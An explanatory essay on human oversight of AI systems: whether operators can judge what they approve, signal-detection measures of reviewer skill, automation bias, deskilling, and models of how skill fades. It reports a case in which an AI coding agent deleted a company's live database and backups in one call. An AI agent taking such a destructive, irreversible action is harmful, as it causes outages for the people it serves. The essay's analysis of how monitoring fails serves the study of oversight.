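# Human oversight of AI decisions: whether operators can judge what they approve, and whether that judgement lasts

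## What an operator has to judge

Human oversight means that a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. Examples include a radiologist checking an automated reading of a scan and a software engineer reading a change that an AI system wrote. The person who does this while the system is in use is the operator. Oversight is meant to lower risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk. An operator who approves everything reduces no harm, so the value of oversight depends on the operator's skill at seeing when the system is about to do something it should not.

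An operator might, for example, be an engineer three months into a first job at a company that sells booking software. The company leaves server upkeep to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps and can run commands itself. When the agent proposes to restart a service, delete old files or change a database table, the engineer clicks "approve" or "reject" before anything happens.

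### Before, during or after the action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this engineer as "in the loop" because every action waits for a person's approval. A company that finds this too slow can put the engineer "on the loop" instead. The agent then runs commands without waiting, while the engineer watches and steps in on exceptions. This saves many clicks, but the engineer now needs some signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. A person "over the loop" sets the agent's objectives and reviews its performance in aggregate, perhaps by reading a sample of the previous week's commands every Monday.

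Someone who reviews decisions afterwards has time and often knows how things turned out. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the harm may already have happened by then, and errors outside the sample may never be found. The arrangements can also be combined. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in the model's accuracy across many patients and retrains it.

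### Three abilities behind one click

Whichever arrangement the company picks, the engineer's decision draws on three abilities that are easy to run together.

To tell whether an output is wrong, an operator has to judge the specific case. If an agent proposes to delete a folder that it describes as unused, the engineer has to know, or find out, which programs read from that folder, because the agent's record with other folders cannot show whether this one is in use.

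An operator decides how far to trust the system in general by judging that record. Suppose the agent is right 99 times in 100 when it clears old logs and 80 times in 100 when it edits network rules. An engineer who knows this can approve the log commands quickly and slow down for the network ones. This is calibrated reliance, which means accepting a system's output about as often as it deserves and rejecting it where it is likely to be wrong. But knowing that one network command in five is faulty does not identify the faulty one. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, draw a similar distinction for a forensic analyst whose software proposes a suspect. They separate the question "Is this a match?" from "Should I trust this output?" and argue that software which opens with a recommendation tends to blur the two.

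Decision magnitude is how large and how reversible a decision's consequences are, whether or not the decision is correct. In April 2026 an AI coding agent made a single call to a cloud provider that deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the agent later blamed a wrong assumption about which environment the call would affect. The agent acted autonomously, so the case isn't evidence that a reviewer failed, but it illustrates the difficulty a reviewer would have faced. The same kind of deletion is routine on a test system, and a reviewer may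 find little in a command's wording to show that it will take a business offline.

The expected loss from approving a command is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost if it is, so an operator has to be able to judge both. A log command with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and a $50 repair bill has an expected loss of $5. A database command with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and a $500,000 repair bill has an expected loss of $5,000. An engineer who could judge how reliable the agent was, but not how large the losses might be, would spend more time checking the log command.

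The same distinction matters in a dispute over Amazon's response to outages on its retail site in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. An internal briefing had described incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure took down a lot with it. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it required no such sign-off, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that one incident came from an engineer acting on inaccurate information. The reported rule would help with engineers who misjudge how much damage a change could do. But by Amazon's account, the engineer failed to notice that information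 was wrong, and a senior engineer's sign-off would help with that only if the senior engineer would have noticed.

### What the operator needs, and what wears away

An engineer's ability to judge a decision is of no use if the reject button does nothing. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions and argue that an operator is effective if and only if all four are met, each to a degree that suits the setting.

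- **Causal power**: the operator can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that malfunctions leaves only what they call a pseudo-option.
- **Epistemic access**: the operator knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.
- **Self-control**: the operator can decide on a course and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. Work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders defeats this condition.
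- **Fitting intentions**: the operator wants to reduce the risk. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debts from 2016 to 2019, many staff passed notices without proper review because, on the EDPS account, management wanted volume.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list of conditions. They define it as knowing what to do and being able to do it, so they treat it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. By that reasoning, a company does not transfer responsibility to a beginner by having them review commands they cannot understand.

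Inexperience harms epistemic access most. The junior engineer does not know what the folder feeds, what the agent usually gets wrong, or which table holds every customer's bookings. Inexperience can also weaken causal power. Someone who has never halted a half-finished migration may not know how, and people who feel underqualified hesitate to overrule a system that seems expert. In the scheme of Sterz and colleagues, training can help with all four conditions, but knowledge of the field helps only with causal power and epistemic access, so a veteran is as exposed as anyone to boredom and bad incentives. The scheme is based on argument and earlier psychology, and its proponents say that parts of the mapping still need empirical work.

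Other conditions may weaken over time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite evidence against it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes omissions, where a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, from commissions, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement the person had already reached. The bias becomes more likely as the system improves, because an operator who has approved 3,000 good commands in a row has sensible reasons to pay attention to other things. When nothing bad follows, the operator can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues interpret this as a failure of self-control, or as a sign that the operator's intentions no longer fit the job.

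Operators can also lose epistemic access if their knowledge decays. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is not learning a skill in the first place because a system did the work that would have taught it. An engineer who repaired databases by hand for ten years and has since only approved repairs is at risk of deskilling, while a junior engineer who has never repaired one is at risk of never-skilling. Both may look capable while the agent is running, and only their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task without the system, would expose the gap. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to supervise work that it does better than they can.

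How often never-skilling happens is unknown. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, found many warnings about it but few data. *AI as Teammate* (2026) reports no direct evidence in clinical trainees. It also conjectures that never-skilling might escape notice because tests that look for a decline in a skill assume the person once had it.

### Why an approval rate is no measure of skill

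A company can most easily find out how often its reviewers click "approve". Suppose the agent proposes 200 commands in a week, 20 of them faulty, and two reviewers each see all 200.

| | Faulty commands flagged (of 20) | Sound commands flagged (of 180) | Approval rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 16 | 4 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.022 | 2.85 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 18 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

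Both reviewers approve 180 commands, but Reviewer A stops most of the bad ones, while Reviewer B flags one command in ten whether it is faulty or not, which is no better than chance. A real approval rate can hide the same difference. The EDPS quotes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure does not show whether the officers departed from the recommendation in just the cases where it was wrong, which would be superb oversight, or at random, which would be close to no oversight.

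What separates the two reviewers is a pair of numbers. The hit rate is the share of real errors that an operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the operator wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The formula assumes that every command gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which varies from command to command but is stronger on average for faulty ones. The impressions from faulty and correct commands form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer flags any command whose impression is above a personal threshold. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of such a curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16)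 is about −1. So d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves. For reviewer A it is 0.84 − (−2.01), or 2.85. For reviewer B the two terms are equal, so d' is 0.

This subtraction separates skill from readiness to object. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example in which one person has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and another has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. With equal numbers of each kind of case, the first is right 84 per cent of the time and the second 74 per cent, yet both have a d' of about 2. They tell the two kinds apart equally well, but the second says "yes" on much weaker evidence. The usual measure of that threshold is c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied this distinction to oversight.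 It matters there because an operator who cannot see errors needs knowledge, while one who sees them and keeps quiet may need a different manager.

An AI system can change how much evidence operators need before they say yes, and so which mistakes they make, without detectably changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed detectably between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 below a cautious baseline of 1.16, while the group with exploration tools stayed near the baseline. Participants who knew more about the task had a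 higher d' but no different threshold, and Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible. That conclusion goes rather far, because the participants were members of the public who solved twenty word puzzles each.

These measures require both cases with errors and cases without, since a reviewer who flags everything scores perfectly on a test made up only of errors. They also require enough errors. If the agent makes two mistakes in a month and the reviewer catches both, the hit rate is 1.0, for which z has no finite value. The standard correction that Wixted gives replaces this rate with 1 − 0.5/N for N errors, which here gives 0.75, a reasonable figure given how little evidence two catches provide. When there are too few errors, the tester can plant known ones, called seeded errors, among the real cases.

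Calculating d' also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is clear when a database has been deleted, but for an AI system that shortlists job applicants it depends on which standard of fairness one adopts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that for many oversight tasks the true answer is unsettled. d' also doesn't account for how serious an error is. It counts a missed typo and a missed deletion of the customer records as one miss each, so a reviewer could have an excellent score and still approve the most damaging command of the year.

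Junior clinicians may lack the experience to detect a flawed assumption in an AI system's output. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) warns that where their own reasoning is underdeveloped, "oversight becomes fragile". Junior engineers are in much the same position. Can a beginner become a competent operator while the system does the work? And when an experienced operator oversees an agent that is nearly always right, how would anyone know whether the operator's judgement is still good?

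## Theory: how judgement is learned and how automation wears it away

Whether a beginner can become a competent operator depends partly on whether doing the job teaches them anything. After years of practice, some professionals make excellent snap judgements, while others who are equally experienced do no better than novices. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to explain the difference, which they approached from opposite sides. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined carrying it out and found that it was good enough. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and remained confident in his forecasts even after figures from the training school showed that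 they were nearly worthless.

The two psychologists agreed on more than they had expected. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory that supplies the answer. If so, skilled intuition has two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. An operator needs ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards whether an output or a decision was correct.

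Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and a few of the cues they used were not yet in the medical literature. Experts who make long-range political forecasts do not meet the first condition. In Philip Tetlock's research they did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible.

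People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, did not wash his hands, and so passed the disease to the people he suspected. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings like this "wicked" environments.

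### The operator's job against the two conditions

The engineer who approves an AI agent's server commands has valid cues to learn. If a program reads from a folder, the code or the access logs will usually show it. Cues to the agent's mistakes are less dependable. Endsley (2023) points out in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot read the logic of a machine-learning system as they could read a set of rules, and that the system may change after they have formed an understanding of it. What the engineer learns about this agent's usual mistakes may be out of date with the next version, even though their knowledge of databases may stay useful for decades.

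Feedback is even patchier. If the engineer approves a command that takes the website down, they hear about it within minutes, but if the command breaks the nightly backup, nobody may notice until someone needs the backup. A rejected command does not run, so the engineer may never find out whether it would have done any harm. Even a mistaken rejection looks like a success, because nothing broke, which puts the engineer in a position close to the typhoid doctor's.

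An operator can also be an expert in one part of the job and a novice in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an engineer might have excellent judgement about log files, where the agent errs often and visibly, and hardly any about database changes. The engineer's confidence is a poor guide to where their expertise ends, since even experts are poor at telling their sound intuitions from their unsound ones.

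Kahneman and Klein drew together earlier research on intuition. An engineer with half an hour can instead read the code and work out what a command will do, even if they have never seen one like it. But someone who reviews 50 commands a day cannot do this for all of them, and choosing which ones to study is itself a quick judgement.

### How long an operator waits for ten examples

Suppose an operator reviews v outputs a day, a share p of them contain a particular error, and a share f of those errors later come to light. The operator then sees v × p × f revealed cases a day on average, so seeing n of them takes

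days = n / (v × p × f)

The figures below are an illustration with invented inputs, in which the operator reviews 50 outputs a day and needs ten revealed cases to learn what the error looks like.

| Share of outputs with the error (p) | Share of errors later revealed (f) | Working days to see ten revealed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
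| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 |

At 220 working days a year, 2,000 days is about nine years and 10,000 days is about 45 years, longer than most careers. These are averages, and chance would cause large differences between engineers. In the 2,000-day case, an engineer would see an average of 1.1 examples in the first year, and about one engineer in three would see none. If only a fifth of the errors are discovered, about four in five would see none that year.

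The figure of ten cases is a guess. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, but they note that a child does not need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. If five cases were enough, every wait in the table would halve, but an error a hundred times rarer would still take a hundred times as long to learn.

Engineers therefore wait longer to see a system's errors as the system improves. When a developer cuts an error from 1 in 100 outputs to 1 in 10,000, the company gains a safer agent, but its new engineers need 2,000 days instead of 20 to learn what the error looks like. The company could restore the old pace only by having each engineer review 5,000 outputs a day, which leaves less than six seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

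When faults are rare, operators also learn the wrong lesson from objecting. Reviewer A in the earlier example caught 80 per cent of faulty commands and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of sound ones. If one command in 10,000 were faulty, this reviewer would raise about 220 false alarms for every 10,000 commands and have a four-in-five chance of catching the one real fault. Nearly every objection would waste somebody's time. Kahneman and Klein similarly argue that predicting which borrowers will default is a low-validity task for loan officers because defaults are so uncommon.

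Operators are likely to learn the most serious errors last, because developers and employers work hardest to prevent them. Suppose a log error affects 1 command in 100 and costs $50, while a database error affects 1 in 10,000 and costs $500,000. If an engineer approves 50 commands a day and no one catches the errors, log errors cost an average of $25 a day and database errors $2,500. The engineer learns to recognize the log error in about a month and the database error in about nine years. Learning how large a decision's consequences are is harder still, because the engineer has to see what a command leads to as well as whether it was wrong. Someone who has watched 300 deletions on test systems, for example, has learned from each one that deletions are harmless.

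A company can partly overcome this. Fire commanders learned patterns from imagined fires and conversations about fires as well as from real ones, and engineers can study other people's disasters. If 20 engineers shared every revealed case, the 2,000 days would fall to 100, provided that hearing about a case taught as much as judging it. A trainer can also set p directly by seeding errors. The formula assumes a value for how much each piece of feedback teaches, which experiments would have to measure.

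### Bainbridge's ironies

The formula also assumes that an operator learns to recognise each kind of error only from examples of it. But someone who understood how the company's databases store and restore data might recognise a dangerous deletion the first time they saw one. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, feared that automation would weaken this kind of understanding in the people who had it and keep their successors from acquiring it.

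Bainbridge wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The designer's own mistakes can then become a major source of trouble. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and nobody may have thought much about how to support those tasks. The remaining work is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

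Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. When the operator has to step in, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, and running it takes more skill than usual.

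Knowledge also fades without use, because people need to use it often to retrieve it quickly. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience, because people who have not practised will understand little of the theory and remember less. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Besides the risk that older monitors would lose their skills (deskilling), there was a risk that later ones would never acquire them (never-skilling).

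An operator in manual control also has a mental picture of what the plant is currently doing. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A person who suddenly takes over from an automatic system lacks this picture and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought it would not work to have a less skilled person watch and call a supervisor when something looks wrong. The supervisor may also be out of practice, and vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.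 *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, says that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

Her most serious objection is to the checking itself. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to make sure that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions in real time, and the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". That is too strong for some of the work people now do with AI agents, because checking can be easier than producing. An engineer who could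 not write a complicated database migration in ten seconds can still confirm that it points at the test database.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on simulators where that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. It should also fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Seeded errors carry some of the same risk, although operators who know that a tester planted them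 have less reason to blame the system.

She calls it the "final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper is a five-page argument that draws on small studies of industrial plants and cockpits, and some parts apply better than others to approving AI outputs. Clicking "approve" doesn't require the fine hand control that adjusting a valve does. An agent that waits for permission also gives its operator time, whereas a chemical reaction continues while the operator decides. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. An operator who can hold a command for an hour can use that time to work out the current state of the system, but an hour won't replace knowledge they have forgotten or never had.

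### Lost skill and lost awareness

Later researchers called the operator's difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People who have been overseeing an automated system are handicapped when it fails and they must take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attribute this to a possible loss of skill and a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening. Skill fades over months or years and takes a long time to rebuild, whereas awareness can be lost in minutes, and a competent person can often recover it by reading the recent history.

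Suppose the booking company's engineer comes back from lunch to find the agent at step 40 of a database migration, asking permission for step 41. An engineer who has only lost track can read the previous steps and then decide. One who has forgotten how migrations fail, or never knew, still can't judge step 41 after reading them. A good progress summary helps the first engineer but does little for the second, who would benefit more from weekly practice on a simulator. That practice wouldn't show either of them what the agent did that morning.

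Most of the early experimental evidence concerns awareness. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge, and then made the program fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

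Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked for a division of labour that would keep people involved. Thirty students played a game in which they eliminated coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The experimenters tried ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer. In some of the ten-minute trials, they switched the students to full manual control at random moments for a minute at a time. Students eliminated the most boxes when they planned and chose the moves themselves and the computer helped to carry them out, and fewer when the computer also helped to devise the strategy.

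*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later report by the same two researchers on 30 people doing a task of this type, found a drawback to this division of labour. People who had been taken out of the execution of the task recovered less well when the automation failed. They were students playing a new game, so they had little skill to lose, and a skill can hardly decay in a ten-minute trial. The harm therefore probably came from lost awareness or the sudden change of role. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also separates loss of awareness from loss of manual skill. It reports that few studies had systematically tested intermediate levels of automation and that their results were somewhat mixed.

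Kaber and Endsley describe an accident in which a crew lost awareness of their aircraft's state but kept the skill to fly it. The autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine, so the crew did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer do so. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

Endsley later generalised from about 30 years of such research to an "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening and be able to take over. People are also bad at noticing their own loss of awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their awareness had very little relation to objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 per cent believed that autopilot improved their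 awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. Some of what she wrote in 2023 about the limits of AI is already out of date, but by her reasoning more capable systems make the conundrum worse.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) examines whether people can judge what they approve when using AI agents, and whether that judgement lasts. A person using an agent must pursue a goal, follow a long, fast stream of steps, and judge each request for approval. The paper argues that doing this for long wears away the abilities it requires. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train systems on human responses, so that careless oversight shapes the next system. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on fading skills comes from general AI use rather than from people whose job is to oversee agents.

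### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Bainbridge explained how skill fades without practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, offer a reason a well-run organisation might let it fade. In their model, people and an automated checker both look for a particular kind of error. Maintaining human skill costs money, because staff who practise by hand work more slowly than the automated system. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, aiming to minimise the sum of this cost and the expected harm from missed errors.

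Gan and Gan measure evidence by the square of d', the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squares add up:

total d'² = baseline + human capability + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people without specialist training can detect, at 0.25. They fix the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, which puts the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations. The share of errors detected is then the proportion of a bell curve below d' − 1.645.

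Their numbers imply that one more unit of skill improves detection much less when reviewers work beside a strong checker. Raising reviewers' capability from 0.48 to 1.48 raises detection from about 21 to 37 per cent with no checker, from 53 to 64 per cent beside a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent beside a strong checker that contributes 16. An organisation whose strong checker is nearly always running gets the tiny improvement on most days and the large one only in an emergency, when the checker is not running, so it invests less in reviewers' skill.

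Gan and Gan simulated the choices of three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each starts with the level of skill it would keep after a long period without interruptions, and then its checker fails.

| Checker | Human capability kept | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
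| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weakest checker with the strongest raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while the checker works, but lowers detection at the moment of failure from 75.0 to 21.5 per cent. The organisation with the strong checker has given up routine practice and kept only a little training. Most of its disadvantage disappears within ten periods of the failure, because it starts rebuilding at once.

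The simulation assumes no complacency, since managers foresee the loss of skill and their organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. If the organisation with the medium checker bore only 30 per cent of the harm, it would keep a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and would detect 23 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent when the checker first failed.

The result depends on human skill adding information while the checker is working. If experts mattered only during breakdowns, a better checker would not by itself make them less valuable. The result also depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra piece of evidence helps less than the one before. In the model, returns diminish at every level of evidence if the permitted false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent. Under a stricter limit, a reviewer needs a good deal of evidence before objecting, so a little more from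 the checker can make the reviewer's contribution more useful. Even then, the original result holds once the checker, with only baseline human evidence, catches at least half the errors. Outside the model, some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and cheap, effective training could replace the lost practice.

The percentages are simulated and do not describe any real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration: skill decays by 15 per cent a period, and a working checker has a 3 per cent chance of being out of action in the next period. They assume that everyone recognises a breakdown when it happens, and that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. They leave out situation awareness and the way people use a working checker, including automation bias, so the model covers only lost skill. They cite records from colonoscopy and aviation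 that show people performing worse unaided where automation is routine, but acknowledge that the records do not isolate the mechanism.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails. In a separate calculation, Gan and Gan show what this plan requires. In their example, reviewers need a capability of 1 to catch enough errors unaided, and they lose 10 per cent of their capability each period. Training starts when the checker fails but takes four periods to have any effect, so the reviewers face four rounds of decisions before it helps them.

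If they start at exactly 1, their capability is 0.90 in the second round, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth, so they fall short in all but the first. To have 1 left after three rounds of loss, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, which then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000. In general, the starting stock is the required capability divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. Because the losses compound, a lag of 12 periods would require a starting stock of about 3.19.

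The requirement is smaller if people already in training will qualify in time, if checking by hand during the breakdown maintains people's skill, or if the breakdown ends early. Gan and Gan propose estimating the quantities from staff tests and training records, using trainees' time to competence as a cautious estimate of the lag. That lag could be very long for rare errors. An engineer who sees one revealed example every 200 working days, as in the 2,000-day case above, will not become competent during a breakdown of a few weeks unless a trainer supplies the examples.

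### When a small reserve is a sound choice

Keeping reviewers in practice seems a poor reason to use a worse checker. In Gan and Gan's long simulations, which include the breakdowns, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0 per cent. The strong checker's organisation does worse during breakdowns, missing 41.3 per cent against 23.0 per cent, but breakdowns take up only a fifth of the time. Its expected costs are also lower. When all three organisations start with the same skill, the cost per period in the model's units is 1.835 with the weak checker, 1.203 with the medium one and 0.701 with the strong one.

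Besides relying on skilled reviewers, an organisation can delay the decision, suspend the service, keep a second checker, bring in outside experts or tell its reviewers to object more readily. In the simulation, raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent lifts the strong-checker organisation's detection at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but it also quadruples the number of needless objections. The booking company may lose very little by pausing the agent for a day, whereas a flight crew cannot shut down an aircraft in the air and, as Bainbridge noted, must stabilise it instead.

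The case for a small reserve is strong when the organisation knows how often breakdowns happen and would bear the harm itself. It is weaker when the same event can disable the checker and create new errors, as a major software change might, or when an attacker can wait for a breakdown. In such cases an organisation may prefer a minimum standard, such as requiring that its reviewers can always catch at least half of the errors unaided. In Gan and Gan's illustration, this standard raises the costs of the organisation with the strong checker by 0.106 a period, or about 15 per cent, to 0.807. An organisation with the medium checker pays 1.203, so on these numbers the strong checker is still the better choice even after paying to keep reviewers skilled. The comparison assumes that the organisation starts with enough skilled reviewers to meet the standard. An organisation whose junior staff had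 never learned to check unaided would have to train them first.

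## Experiments on learning when to trust a system

How quickly an operator learns a system's errors depends on how much they learn from each case whose outcome they see. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured this learning over 50 quick decisions. They recruited 200 people online and showed them one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI stated which colour had more dots and how confident it was, for example 80 per cent. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether that judgement was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how well the AI's stated confidence predicted whether it was right.

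The AI was right half the time in all four groups, so a person who always believed it would score 50 per cent. The groups differed in how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

| AI's stated confidence | Best rule for the participant | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
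| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People who worked with the overconfident AI caught 38 per cent of its errors early on and 81 per cent by the end. By then they also accepted 92 per cent of its correct answers, so they were not catching errors by rejecting everything. People in the standard group went from catching 52 per cent of errors to 82 per cent, and from wrongly rejecting 28 per cent of correct answers to 10 per cent. Those averages correspond to a rise in sensitivity, d', from about 0.6 to 2.2.

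The reversed signal, in which high confidence usually meant a wrong answer, was much harder to learn. In this group, 44 per cent failed to get above 60 per cent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups. An agent that expresses the most confidence about the commands it most often gets wrong would therefore be hard to supervise even with perfect feedback.

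### Learning from surprise

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which each person carries two numbers. Baseline trust, b, is how far the person believes the AI whatever confidence it reports. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the person's belief follows the reported confidence. If the AI reports confidence c, the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right is given by

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

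Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a warning.

Feedback changes both numbers through a prediction error, δ, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus v:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × δ

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

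The more an outcome surprises the person, the more their trust changes. The average participant began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, and so believed that the AI was 89 per cent likely to be right when it reported 90 per cent confidence. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, δ is −0.89. For errors by the overconfident AI, Li and Steyvers estimated learning rates of 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. These reduce b to 0.19 and w to 0.59, so the next time the AI reports 90 per cent, the participant puts its chance of being right at 82 per cent. The error also lowers trust in answers that the AI gives with less confidence. At a reported 50 per cent, trust drops from 65 to 55 per cent.

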